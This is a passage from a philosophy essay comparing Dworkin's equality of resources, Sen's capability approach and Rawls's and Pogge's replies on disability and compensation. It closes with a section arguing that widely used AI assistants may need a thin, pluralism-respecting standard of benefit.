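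The distinction can be harsh in borderline cases, and Dworkin admits that it is a matter of degree. Fleurbaey (2007), *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind in his hair, crashes, and needs an operation he may not be able to pay for. Although he chose to ride without a helmet, he did not choose to crash. Fleurbaey argues that nobody should be held responsible for bad luck as such, because even people who like taking risks do not want to lose.

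In one of Dworkin's examples, everyone starts with 40,000. Half keep it and half invest it. Three in four investors double their money, and the fourth loses everything. Dworkin would leave the winners with 80,000 and the losers with nothing. Other egalitarians, such as Le Grand, would make the winners share with the losers so that every investor ended up with 60,000. Dworkin replies that if winners had to share, nobody would gamble, and people who enjoy a risky life could not have one. This reply is convincing about casinos but much less so about the motorcyclist, who was not looking for a life in which he might die for lack of an operation.

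Fleurbaey also shows that it is often possible to reach Dworkin's result without blaming anyone for their luck. If officials judge people by what they would have had if they had been cautious, the losing investors are owed nothing, because they could have kept their 40,000.

### Why nobody auctions Adrian

Health and talent affect what people can do with land and money, so Dworkin counts them as resources too. He calls them personal resources, as opposed to impersonal ones such as income. *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* (Brown, 2010) explains why he would not have the auctioneer sell them. Suppose that Adrian can grow far more food than Claude with the same effort. If the right to Adrian's labour were for sale, others would bid heavily for it, and he would have to spend most of his clamshells to stay in charge of his own time. He would then have little choice but to farm, even if he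 would rather write poetry. Claude could buy his own labour for very little, so Adrian would envy him, a result Dworkin calls the slavery of the talented.

Some critics think Dworkin gave up on auctioning people's labor too soon. One reply, which Brown discusses, is that Adrian has an expensive taste for leisure and should pay for it like anyone else. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) instead questions whether the talented would envy the untalented, and whether the auction would enslave the talented in particular. It argues that without the auction, the talented keep an advantage that no egalitarian can justify. Brown defends Dworkin by appealing to liberty. Treating people with equal concern includes leaving them enough freedom to find a life they think worth living, and someone who has to work full time at his most lucrative job does not have that freedom.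 On this view, a community may owe Claude money because he lacks talent, but it must not take ownership of Adrian to raise it.

### Insurance that nobody bought

A person who is blind from birth cannot insure against blindness, because an insurer would know that it had to pay and would charge more than the benefit was worth. Dworkin therefore asks what insurance people would have bought if they had all had equal wealth, had known how common blindness was, and had thought they were equally likely to be blind. These hypothetical buyers keep their own values and attitudes to risk, unlike the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

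Suppose that 1 person in 50 is blind and that people would on average buy cover of 30,000 a year. Ignoring running costs, the premium is the risk multiplied by the cover:

1/50 × 30,000 = 600

In a country of a million people, a tax of 600 a year on everyone raises 600 million, enough to pay 30,000 to each of the 20,000 blind people. The government collects the premium as tax and pays out the benefit as a disability allowance.

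The calculation also limits what the community owes. Suppose some people would need 500,000 a year to consider themselves fully compensated for blindness. The premium for that would be 10,000 a year, and most people would rather spend the money on the life they will probably have. Dworkin takes this as a reason to stop at 30,000. Rawls says we have a duty towards people with severe disabilities, but he is unsure how heavy it is and has no comparable way of setting the amount.

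Dworkin treats lack of talent in the same way. People could insure against being unable to earn a given income. If the premium were a flat sum, someone who bought generous cover and turned out to have a film star's talent might have to act full time just to pay it. That would bring back the slavery of the talented, so Dworkin expects people to prefer premiums that take a larger share of their actual income as it rises. In a later book, he concludes that a tax system modelled on this insurance would be fairly steeply progressive.

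Payouts, unlike premiums, depend on what people could earn rather than what they do earn, and claimants have to prove that they cannot earn more. Brown gives the example of Jane and John, who both insure for an income at the thirtieth percentile, meaning one that 30 per cent of people do not exceed. Premiums take 25 per cent of a low income, 50 per cent of a middling one and 75 per cent of a high one. Jane, who could earn at the eightieth percentile, can take a part-time job at the thirtieth, pay only 25 per cent, and live decently. John can reach the thirtieth percentile only by working as hard as he can at the job he does best. If he works less, he falls below the insured level and gets nothing, because he could have earned it. Brown calls this the slavery of the not so talented, and argues that people who thought carefully about ending up like John would choose more lenient rules. That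 seems right, and it also shows how much the scheme depends on whose guess about the imaginary policy one accepts.

### Envy after the payout

A blind person who receives 30,000 a year may still prefer a sighted person's position. The philosopher Michael Otsuka argues that the distribution then fails the envy test, so Dworkin has not achieved equality of resources by his own standard. Dworkin could insist on removing all envy, but no sum of money would make up for some disabilities, and the transfers would leave everyone in what Otsuka calls "mutually shared misery".

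Dworkin later admitted that he had left some doubt in 1981 about whether insurance would be enough. He settled the matter in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), which reprints the early papers with new chapters, and in an essay two years later. He held that equality of resources requires that people face risks on equal terms, not that they remain equal afterward. So the envy test compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will go blind.

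Otsuka tests Dworkin's view by imagining a horrible mental illness that anyone may develop, for which the only insurance is very expensive and pays for a treatment that barely works. Researchers then discover a miracle cure, and cheap insurance covers it. Otsuka thinks that society has come much closer to equality. Dworkin denies this and says that the discovery only raises a new question, whether everyone has an equal chance to insure for the cure. Williams, who defends Dworkin in the exchange with Otsuka, suggests that Dworkin is telling a community how to act, and a community cannot act unjustly by failing to provide a cure that nobody has found. One can still say that a world with the cure is fairer in some other sense.

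Otsuka's second case is harder to answer. If equal prospects are enough, the auctioneer could hand out unequal piles of clamshells by lot, provided people could insure against getting a small one. Yet Dworkin says the auction would have no appeal if people started with different amounts of money. His reply, as Williams and Otsuka report it, concerns inheritance. He argues that letting some people start life with larger gifts is unequal, but so is taxing people differently because they choose to give their money away, and that a steeply progressive tax on gifts is a fair compromise. Williams concedes that this does not quite meet the challenge. He suggests instead that the castaways would not want to be forced into such a lottery, and that they can hold one afterwards if they like to gamble.

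### Can an imaginary choice bind anyone?

The other objection is that the blind person never turned down a bigger policy. Real insurance turns brute luck into option luck because people choose whether to buy it. Hypothetical insurance involves no such choice, so it is hard to see why the claimant would be responsible for a small payout.

In *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin tries to move from real insurance to imaginary insurance through three cases. In the first, everyone has the same chance of developing a disabling disease at forty, and it strikes at random. In the second, the disease is genetic, but no one knows who carries the gene. He thinks a community treats its members fairly in both cases if it ensures that they can all buy as much cover as they choose at market rates. In the third, everyone knows from the start who will fall ill, so no insurance market can exist. Dworkin argues that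 the community should then provide roughly what people would have bought in the other two cases. It would be odd if people lost their claim to help because a genetic test had become available.

The steps give a good reason to pay the benefit, but a weaker reason to think the recipient must be content with it. In the real market, a cautious person could buy cover of 60,000 and a reckless one could buy none. Under the imaginary scheme, both get the average policy because nobody knows what each would have chosen. Brown notes Fleurbaey's objection that this averaging ignores the separateness of persons, since what one person receives depends on how much risk others would have taken. The 30,000 is therefore better understood as a public estimate of fair terms than as the result of anyone's choice. According to course notes from Pomona College, the average policy also might not pay for adequate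 housing, food and clothing, and it would then be hard to tell disabled people that the community cares equally about their lives.

### When insurance pays the wrong person

The economist John Roemer raised a problem that would remain even if everyone's hypothetical choices were known. Suppose that a woman has an even chance of being able-bodied or disabled. She has a total income of 100 to divide between the two possibilities, and a unit of income set aside for one is a unit less for the other. If she gets *a* when able, she gains 2√*a* units of satisfaction from it. If she gets *d* when disabled, she gains only √*d*, because the disability prevents her from enjoying many of the things that money can buy. She wants to maximise her expected satisfaction:

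½ × 2√*a* + ½ × √*d*, where *a* + *d* = 100

An extra unit of income adds 1/√*a* to her satisfaction when she is able and 1/(2√*d*) when she is disabled. At the best division these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one state to the other. So √*a* = 2√*d*, and *a* is four times *d*. She assigns 80 to the able state and 20 to the disabled one.

If she would otherwise have had 50 whether able or disabled, the insurance takes 30 from her when she is disabled and adds it to her income when she is able. Her satisfaction is then about 17.9 when able and 4.5 when disabled, compared with 14.1 and 7.1 without insurance. Equal welfare would require the opposite division, 20 when able and 80 when disabled, which gives her about 8.9 in both cases. So Dworkin's insurance can give a disabled person less, which was Sen's complaint about utilitarianism.

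Fleurbaey proves more generally that, in a perfect insurance market, people with the same tastes and prospects end up with the allocation that maximises the sum of their satisfaction, whatever happens. This works well when bad luck only costs people money, as with fire and theft, but badly when it also makes money less useful to them, as an accident may. Fleurbaey extends the point to people born with low earning power.

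How serious this problem is depends on how disability affects the value of money. Suppose a disability doesn't reduce anyone's enjoyment but creates costs of 30 a year for care and equipment. Someone with the same square-root satisfaction in both states would then assign 65 to the disabled state and 35 to the able one, which leaves 35 to spend either way. Many disabilities are probably more like this. Dworkin can also deny that sensible people maximise expected satisfaction. When he discusses insurance against low earnings, he expects prudent people to buy enough for a decent standard of living, and someone with that aim would never move money away from the disabled state if 20 was too little to live on. But Dworkin must then say which attitude to risk is prudent and what standard of living is decent, and he had hoped that the market would make such judgments unnecessary.

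Roemer (1985) argues in *Equality of Talent* that the only coherent conception of equal resources implies equal welfare. Roughly, if every trait that helps people get satisfaction from income counts as a resource, then compensating people for what they lack makes them equally satisfied. To avoid this result, Dworkin has to distinguish people's ambitions, for which they are responsible, from their endowments, for which they are not. Arneson (1989) doubts that this distinction is clear. A person who cannot use his legs did not fully choose his preferences, and it would be absurd to hold him responsible for failing to develop aims that require no walking. Roemer (2002) still credits Dworkin with coming much closer than Rawls to a theory that equalises what people did not choose while letting the results of their choices differ.

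### Do real markets measure anything like this?

The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 2004 that Dworkin misunderstands how the auction works, because there is no conceptual connection between an auction and the absence of envy. The island example supports him, because giving everyone the same number of clamshells is what prevents envy there. Equal piles of land and wine would pass the envy test without any auction. And if Bruce had 300 clamshells and the same tastes as Adrian, the auction would run just as smoothly but leave Bruce with three times as much of everything as Adrian.

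Heath also says that Dworkin's results hold only under highly idealised conditions. Real buyers have unequal incomes, sellers hide defects, and some firms face no competition. So the results don't support Dworkin's practical conclusion that equality creates a presumption in favour of markets, and an egalitarian about resources doesn't need that presumption.

Bamford (2013), in *Egalitarian taxation*, replies that Heath overlooks why the theory uses a market, which is to find the true opportunity cost of what each person takes. Dworkin never supported unregulated markets. He would have the state correct for monopoly, pollution and missing information, and tax the fortunate to pay for the insurance. This is a fair defence of the auction as a definition of equal shares. But we would need empirical evidence, which the island example can't provide, to know whether a particular regulated market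 gets closer to those shares than a public programme would.

Samuel Freeman, a former student of Rawls, raises the related objection that opportunity costs depend on who may own what and which contracts the courts will enforce. If so, Dworkin needs a theory of justice before the bidding starts, and his argument is circular. Bamford answers that Dworkin starts from the most neutral rules he can find, which protect people and their property and otherwise leave them as free as possible to bid and trade. Freeman could reply that Rawls would choose different rules and also call them neutral.

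### Prices in place of a theory of the good

Rawls had no principled way to choose a weight for comparing Ann's higher income with Ben's greater powers. For goods that people can buy and sell, Dworkin gets the weights from the bidding. If a plot costs 10 clamshells and a bottle costs 5, a plot counts for twice as much as a bottle in anyone's share. Bamford points out that one person setting all the prices would have to rely on her own view of what matters in life, even if she meant to be fair. In the auction, everyone's view affects the prices, and everyone has the same number of clamshells.

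Like any thin standard, this one is not neutral in its effects. Adrian went from 8 plots to 5 because Bruce changed his mind about farming. A congregation that must worship in the centre of a crowded city will find its religion expensive, as Rawls's cathedral builders do. Dworkin accepts this because the congregation takes up land that other people want for their own plans. He would call two people equal if they entered a fair auction with the same number of clamshells and faced the same risks on the same terms, even if one used her share to found a hospital and the other spent his on wine.

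## The conversion objection and the resourcists' replies

Rawls set serious disability aside so that he could compare citizens by their primary goods alone. Sen argued in his 1979 lecture, two years before Dworkin's papers appeared, that this omission reveals a fault in the whole method. He was criticising *resourcism*, the view that we should compare people's shares by the resources they hold rather than by their happiness or success. Rawls, Dworkin and the philosopher Thomas Pogge have each defended a version of resourcism against him, in ways that are incompatible with one another.

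### Sen's argument against primary goods

Sen returns to the disabled man whose claim a satisfaction metric understates. The difference principle gives him neither more nor less because of his disability, since it counts only primary goods and he may have as many of those as anyone. Rawls had argued that such cases should be left out because they distract us by making us think of people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

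Arrow had made a similar point in 1973 about people with haemophilia, who need expensive treatment to be about as safe from bleeding as everyone else. It would be odd to call such a person as well off as a healthy neighbour just because the two have the same income.

People's needs vary with their health, climate, location, work and body size, so the argument does not depend on rare conditions. A tall labourer in a cold town needs more food and thicker clothes than a small clerk in a warm one. Sen says that if people were very similar, an index of primary goods might be quite a good way to judge how well off they are. Because they are not, he says, using primary goods alone leads to "a partially blind morality".

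Sen traces the mistake to what he calls an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's theory. In Sen's view, advantage is a relationship between people and goods, but Rawls treats the goods themselves as the advantage. Utilitarians avoid this error because they value income for the happiness it brings, but they look only at people's mental reactions. Sen wants to measure what goods enable people to do, which lies between the goods and those reactions. He points out that Rawls justifies his list of primary goods partly by what the goods on it let people do, but then counts income instead of what income does for people.

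In Sen's alternative, a *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as moving about or being well fed. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. A rich man who fasts for religious reasons and a poor man who cannot buy food may be equally hungry, but only the rich man has the capability to be well fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* stresses that the opportunity must be substantial. A law that lets everyone enter the library does not give someone who cannot get up its steps the capability to enter.

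Sen proposes that egalitarians should care about *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, get enough nourishment, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. He presents this as an extension of Rawls's approach, and notes that his criticism of primary goods would stand even if readers rejected the proposal.

### Equal incomes, unequal journeys

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build on Sen's notation to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary:

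b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for the resources available to a person, s for the relevant conditions of their society, c for their personal characteristics, and b for the functionings they achieve. The function f is a pattern of use that the person chooses. For example, one family may use a spare room as a study while another lets it to a lodger. The person's freedom is the set of all the b they could achieve by choosing among the resources and patterns of use open to them. A *conversion factor* is any condition in s or c that determines how much someone can do with a given resource. Strong legs, for example, help make a two-storey house safe to live in, so an older person who grows weaker may become less safe there even though the house has not changed.

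London and Heidari count an AI system as a resource, as they do information. A virtual assistant that helps people read text and order groceries may therefore do much more for one owner than for another.

Rawls's own formula, index = f(x, p), also included personal features, p, but he assumed they were the same for everyone. Suppose Nadia and Omar have equal incomes, and each has 200 a month left for travel. Nadia takes the bus, which costs 5 a trip. Omar uses a wheelchair and the buses have steps, so he has to take an adapted taxi, which costs 20 a trip.

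- Nadia can make 200 ÷ 5 = 40 trips.
- Omar can make 200 ÷ 20 = 10 trips.

The town could bring Omar up to 40 trips by giving him another 600 a month for taxis, which changes x. It could instead fit ramps to the buses, which changes s and lets him travel for 5 like everyone else. If he had an injury that physiotherapy could heal, doctors might change c. But someone who compared only their incomes would see nothing to correct.

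Such differences can be large. The National Disability Institute, an American non-profit, estimated in 2020 that a household with an adult whose disability limits their work needs on average 28 per cent more income than a similar household without one to reach the same standard of living. At that rate, the first household would need $64,000 to live as well as the second does on $50,000. The estimate averages across very different conditions and covers only the disadvantages that money can make up for.

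### Rawls: an index that bends

In his late restatement of the theory, Rawls replies to Sen at length and denies that he ignored capabilities. He argues that the two moral powers are themselves capabilities and that he drew up the list of primary goods to serve them. He also doubts that anyone could measure the full range of people's capabilities in practice.

Rawls sets aside people with disabilities so severe that they can never take part in normal social cooperation. Everyone else falls within what he calls the normal range, where he sees two kinds of difference. Some people are more gifted than others. A woman with unusual imagination and impartiality has a better chance of becoming a judge, but Rawls does not think others need a larger share of goods to compensate, provided everyone gets an education and a fair opportunity. Other people fall ill or have accidents and temporarily drop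 below the minimum that cooperation requires. He thinks the index of primary goods can handle their needs because it is more flexible than Sen supposed.

The flexibility comes partly from counting public services as well as private money, so guaranteed health care is part of a person's share. Legislators, who know how common each illness is and what treatment costs, fill in the details. The index also measures what people can expect over a whole life. Suppose 20 citizens each have public cover with an expected value of 3,000 a year. One falls ill and receives treatment worth 60,000, and the other 19 receive nothing. All 20 still had equal shares, because their cover had the same expected value.

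Rawls thinks legislators should extend medical care until spending more on it would lower the overall expectations of the least advantaged. He gives priority to treatment that lets people resume normal working lives, while cosmetic medicine does not seem to him to be a need.

This reply largely answers Arrow's case, since a health service can supply the haemophiliac's treatment. But the 20 citizens had equal expectations only because nobody knew who would fall ill, whereas doctors may diagnose haemophilia in a newborn. Rawls could tell legislators to treat the child as if everyone had faced the same risk, which would bring him close to Dworkin's hypothetical insurance.

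The reply is weaker in Omar's case. He is not ill, and no treatment will restore him to an earlier condition. If he has a full-time job, he is plainly a cooperating member of society. Christopher Lowry, writing on the neutrality dispute between Rawls and Sen, points out that the difference principle addresses inequalities between social positions, not within them. Omar and Nadia may hold the same position, with the same pay and authority, even though he makes a quarter as many journeys as she does. Wheelchair users as a group also do not share a single position that the principle could raise.

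### Dworkin: legs are resources too

Dworkin can deal with Omar's case directly because he counts health and physical ability as personal resources. On his view, Omar and Nadia never had equal resources. This reply largely agrees with Sen. Pogge observes in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that Dworkin and Sen both want society to use money and services to make up for what people lack in body or mind, and that they differ over how to set and justify the amount.

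Sen would give Omar whatever a just distribution of capabilities requires, while Dworkin would give him what the average person would have insured for. If that came to 300 a month, Omar would have 500 to spend on taxis, enough for 25 trips, and Dworkin would think he was owed nothing more. Dworkin wrote that the idea of making people equal in their capacities to achieve desirable states is "barely coherent and certainly bizarre", and that it is frightening to imagine the steps a government would take to bring it about. That seems a fair warning against trying to make everyone equally capable of happiness, but it has much less force against trying to make sure everyone can get to work.

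### Pogge: change the buses, don't grade the passengers

Pogge defends a stricter resourcism. Like Rawls, he does not count people's bodies and talents among their resources, and he denies that justice requires compensation for natural differences as such. But he thinks Sen exaggerates what resourcists must ignore. If one person can earn 900 dollars a month selling fast food in San Diego and another can earn 910 for the same work in Alaska, the Alaskan is worse off, because heating and warm clothes cost more than the extra 10 dollars. A resourcist can account for this by subtracting those costs from the wage. Pogge admits that Rawls and other resourcists had neglected this.

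Pogge extends the approach to many differences between people. A pregnant woman needs more food because her future child has needs too. Differences between the young and the old mostly disappear when we compare whole lives, since nearly everyone will need a school at one age and a pension at another. Many people have frail bodies because they went hungry as children, and Pogge argues that a society whose rules unjustly caused their hunger owes them compensation. It also owes treatment to a child hurt by traffic, because adults chose a road system that makes some accidents almost certain.

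His main proposal is to look for ways in which institutions suit some bodies better than others. If a town directs traffic with signals that people can see but not hear, it treats its blind residents worse than the rest, and it might make up for this by giving them free guide dogs. If the signals also make a sound, the town may not owe them guide dogs. Omar can argue in the same way that the town bought buses for people who can climb steps, so it should either fit ramps or pay for his taxis. He can say this without claiming to be inferior in any way.

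Pogge considers this a great advantage. He argues that a capability theorist who wants to compensate people for their natural endowments has to decide who is worse endowed overall, which would require weighing good health against good looks, or a perfect memory against perfect teeth. He asks whether the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had a severe motor neuron disease and extraordinary gifts, was clearly worse endowed than most people, and whether justice would require taxing able-bodied labourers and clerks to bring his mobility closer to theirs. Many disability groups reject the label "worse endowed", partly because others could use it to justify selective abortion or to give disabled people lower priority for scarce medical treatment.

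Pogge also rejects Sen's charge of fetishism. Everyone agrees that money is only a means, but we may still think it fair to tax two people equally if they do the same job for the same gross wage, even if one of them gets less out of each pound. Being able to move about is also mostly a means, so the charge would count against capabilities too.

This is a good defence against the fetishism charge, but the guide dog example raises a difficulty. The town gives everyone the same traffic lights, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell that silent signals treat blind people worse without asking what blind people can do at a crossing. Pogge therefore seems to need some idea of capability to detect the bias, even if he then describes the remedy in terms of resources.

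Capability theorists can also avoid ranking people overall. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside Sen, sets a separate threshold for each capability and holds that falling below any of them is a failure of justice, however well the person does on the others. Hawking would then have a claim to help with mobility regardless of his gifts in physics.

Elizabeth Anderson similarly holds that people are entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to function as equal citizens in a democracy, and she opposes compensating anyone for natural inequalities above that level. She had criticised Dworkin and others for a kind of equality that would require officials to send people insulting letters about their deficiencies. Pogge parodies Anderson's view in a similar letter, which begins "Dear Naturally Disfavored" and tells the recipient that they need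 special benefits to function as an equal citizen. But a letter offering a wheelchair could say that the recipient needs one to get to the polling station, without mentioning nature.

In her chapter of *Measuring Justice*, a 2010 collection on this dispute, Anderson argues that a capability metric deals better with discrimination against disabled people and attends to the individual differences that matter for democracy. *Capabilities versus Resources* (Kelleher 2013) reports that she also holds that there is a presumption in favour of stating principles of justice in terms of ends, not means. The example of the two taxpayers shows how a resourcist can resist that presumption, so her point about discrimination seems stronger.

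### Who chooses the capabilities?

Arneson (2010), in *Two cheers for capabilities*, calls a theory broadly egalitarian if it sometimes requires helping people who are badly off even when this does not maximize total welfare. Any such theory needs a standard for telling who is worse off. A capability theorist has to choose which capabilities count and how much each one matters. Counting a person's options is not enough, because trivial options, such as being able to chew a particular brand of gum, are also capabilities. Someone has to judge which activities are valuable, and Rawls feared that this would bring back the disputes about the good life that he had introduced primary goods to avoid.

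Nussbaum offers a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- living with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum says her list is open to revision, and believes it can win what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and moral outlooks all accept the same political principles. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* objects that parts of the list are too specific for that. Nussbaum includes choice in matters of reproduction under bodily integrity, which many Catholics reject. The Puritans did not regard leisure as a good, so they would have objected to the inclusion of play. The article suggests using her list as a fuller account of primary goods instead. This might not help, since Rawls also wanted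 citizens of every reasonable faith to be able to accept the primary goods. Making the disputed items less specific, which the article also suggests, looks more promising.

Sen declines to give a fixed list. He expects the weights to depend on the society and leaves much of the choice to public discussion. He also argues that people can often agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose Omar scores 4 out of 10 for mobility and 9 for education, while a neighbour scores 7 for both. If mobility gets a weight of w and education gets 1 − w, Omar's total is 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, and his neighbour's is 7. Omar is worse off whenever w is above 0.4, so citizens who all give mobility a weight between 0.5 and 0.8 will agree that he is worse off.

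Pogge replies that a society also needs to know how much to pay. If w is 0.5, Omar is half a point behind his neighbour, and if w is 0.8, he is 2 points behind. Everyone agrees that he should get something, but his shortfall is four times as large under the second weight. Sen's reply establishes who has a claim but leaves the size of the claim to politics. Rawls also left the weights in his index to legislators, so Pogge's complaint is an awkward one for a Rawlsian to make.

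The best-known attempt to put the approach into practice, the United Nations' Human Development Index, had its own problems. Sen helped to design the index, which in 2002 gave equal weight to life expectancy, education and national income per head, and measured education by adult literacy and school enrolment. Pogge points out that a country where the poorer half can expect to live to 30 and the richer half to 70 gets the same score for life expectancy as one where everyone can expect to live to 50. And a government that wants to raise its literacy score cheaply will teach the people who learn most easily and neglect those with learning disabilities. This is a strong criticism of the index, but the problem comes from averaging across people, and an index of average income has it too.

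On neutrality, Pogge sides with Sen against Rawls. Whether a metric is neutral depends on what is on its list. A list of resources could be partisan if it included, say, access to performances of Verdi, while a list of capabilities can be limited to things nearly everyone needs, such as nourishment and mobility. A government can justify ramps in the same way as a minimum income, by saying that people with almost any aim need to get about. It would find it harder to justify counting hearing as such a need, because some couples in Deaf communities have asked for help to conceive deaf children and would presumably dispute a ranking that treated every hearing person as better off.

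Lowry argues that liberal neutrality cannot fully answer Sen. Rawls has to justify the basic structure to every citizen as free and equal. He can tell a low-paid worker that unequal pay makes even the worst position better than it would otherwise be. But this does not explain to Omar why the same position gives Nadia four times as many journeys, when neither of them chose the difference. To correct disadvantages like Omar's, a state has to identify them, and Lowry says this requires a public ranking of activities and states of being. Citizens would have to debate in politics what makes a life go well, which Rawls had wanted to leave mainly to private life and voluntary associations. Lowry calls this position public value *perfectionism*, perfectionism being the view that a state may act on judgments about which ways of living are better. He adds that the state would use such judgments only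 to give citizens fair terms, and need not urge anyone to live well.

Lowry later withdrew part of this argument, and no longer thinks that the need for a public ranking is enough to establish perfectionism. The withdrawal seems right, because a state can rank mobility above chewing gum on the ground that more people's plans depend on it, which is how Rawls first defended income. The state doesn't have to claim that travellers live better than people who stay at home. The argument works better against neutrality when a state has to weigh mobility against play or education, because people disagree about those weights partly for the same reasons they disagree about how to live. But resourcists face this difficulty too. Pogge accepts that they must choose and weight resources by their importance for standard human needs, and people can disagree about those needs for the same reasons.

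### What remains in dispute

The two sides have moved closer together. Rawls came to agree that basic capabilities are of first importance and that we should always assess the use of primary goods in light of assumptions about those capabilities. He was unsure how far his theory could cover the gravest disabilities, and allowed that if Sen could work out a plausible view of those cases, it might become an essential complement to Rawls's own. Pogge concedes that lists of capabilities are useful for designing a resourcist standard and checking whether it works. For example, if many people above an official poverty line are malnourished, something is wrong with the line or with how families share their income.

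Pogge grants that the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would choose a standard that favours the naturally disadvantaged. People behind the veil care about succeeding in their plans, whatever those are, and would not want to end up with both poor health and a small income. He avoids the conclusion only by rejecting the thought experiment, which a follower of Rawls cannot easily do.

Sen accepts that capabilities are not all that matters to justice. A gang's threats or an illness may keep someone at home and reduce her capability by the same amount, but he thinks a theory of justice should distinguish the two cases. Pogge gives causes much more weight. He thinks a woman disabled by a childhood traffic accident has a stronger claim to compensation than a woman whose identical disability has no social cause, although he adds that a society may choose to treat them alike.

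According to Kelleher, the remaining disagreement is about where duties of justice end. Resourcists accept that a disabled person with an average income is at a disadvantage and that others should care about it, but they deny that justice always requires society to remove it. Pogge imagines six people who grow their own food in a harsh place, one of whom has a fast metabolism and needs 50 percent more food than the others. Growing the extra food takes six hours of labour a day, and the man who needs it tells the other five that justice requires them to join him in working an extra hour each. Pogge believes that decent people would make sure the man had enough to eat, but out of solidarity and not because he had a right to their labour. Pogge says the same about the small number of adults who could not meet their own basic needs even in the most accommodating society.

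A worry about cost underlies this. If justice requires raising the lowest level of capability for as long as more spending would help, the cost may have no limit. Nussbaum answers that institutions should carry the burden and share it out fairly up to a threshold. Kelleher objects that institutions get their money from people, and that Nussbaum assumes it is reasonable to take it from them when she needs to show this. He still thinks capability theorists can meet the demand for at least some capabilities.

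Calling the duty solidarity may change little in a generous country, but it matters when money is short. Suppose the town fits ramps to every bus, and Omar still manages only 30 trips a month because travelling in a wheelchair exhausts him. Pogge would say that the buses now serve Omar as they serve everyone else, and that the town may have strong moral reasons to help him further, but he cannot demand that help as his right. Sen would still count the ten missing trips in judging whether Omar has a fair share.

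## The case for a thin standard in AI systems that serve millions

Omar can make demands of his town because he lives there, pays its taxes and must ride the buses it buys. Users of an AI assistant can't make demands of its developer on the same grounds, because they can decline the product and the company cannot tax or arrest them. But a widely used assistant resembles a public institution in that its developer chooses one set of default behaviours for people who disagree about how to live, most of whom had no say in the choice. If the resemblance is close enough, Rawls's reasons for a thin standard in public life may apply to developers too.

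The argument that AI assistants should measure benefit by the means people have draws on premises from work on other questions. Rawls wrote about states, and Gabriel asks who should choose the principles that govern AI, not how to measure a benefit. Some of the steps from their premises to this conclusion are much weaker than others.

### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

Gabriel starts from what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Thoughtful people hold different beliefs about value, and evidence and reasoning alone are unlikely to make them agree. Even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel thinks this could end in domination, and looks instead for an overlapping consensus on principles that govern only AI.

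In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling apply this concern to two popular aims for AI, that a system should do what people intend and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both aims give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify how the system operates. Suppose a property company uses an assistant to answer its tenants. A tenant asks how to get a broken boiler repaired quickly, but the company would rather wait until spring. Telling the assistant to be helpful does not settle whom it should help, or how to weigh the tenant's warmth against the company's repair bill. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that principles could set out what each party may claim, and that the best principles would come from a fair process of social deliberation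 and have people's active endorsement.

All-purpose means look like a promising measure of benefit to come out of such a process. A Catholic, an atheist and a potter can all accept that an assistant helped someone by explaining a lease or recovering an unpaid wage, but they would not all accept that it helped by making someone more or less devout. Gabriel does not draw this conclusion, though, and is fairly sympathetic to a thicker account in the 2020 paper. Gabriel considers disagreement about well-being relatively narrow, since most people accept that health, shelter, education, autonomy and relationships are parts of it. The objection to making well-being the whole target is that an act such as stealing may be in someone's interest even though they are not entitled to do it.

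Gabriel's survey of the options also shows how far away a consensus may be. Human rights are a leading candidate, and people around the world widely endorse negative rights, such as protection against violence. These rule out certain actions but don't give a developer a goal. Positive rights to food, health care or education would provide goals, and a standard of benefit needs something like them, but they have much less support in practice. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but disagreed about what these words required. Private industry had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate.

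A standard that everyone could accept may still be one that no one has accepted. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that three leading alignment methods (crowdsourcing moral judgments, training on people's feedback about answers, and training on a written list of principles) lack political legitimacy when a system's outputs are morally controversial. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that these are techniques for getting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could supply the values for any of them. The reply seems correct, but a company that picks a thin list by itself still faces what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Nobody can prove that a set of values is right, so its authority has to come from somewhere else, such as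 a vote. A thin list probably narrows the gap, because it gives people less to object to.

The argument is stronger when a developer has to compare users. Gabriel suggests that people behind a veil of ignorance might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, which in a global context means the world's worst-off people. A developer who took this seriously would need a way to identify them that a Kenyan farmer and a Norwegian lawyer could both accept. Incomes, rights and opportunities would serve this purpose better than any particular account of a good life.

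### One adviser for a thousand clients

Human advisers also have mistaken ideas about how to live. If 1,000 people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10 per cent chance of holding a mistaken view of the good, the advisers will mislead 100 people on average, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If all 1,000 people instead consult one adviser with the same chance of error, the average is still 100, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the adviser misleads nobody and a 10 per cent chance that it misleads everybody.

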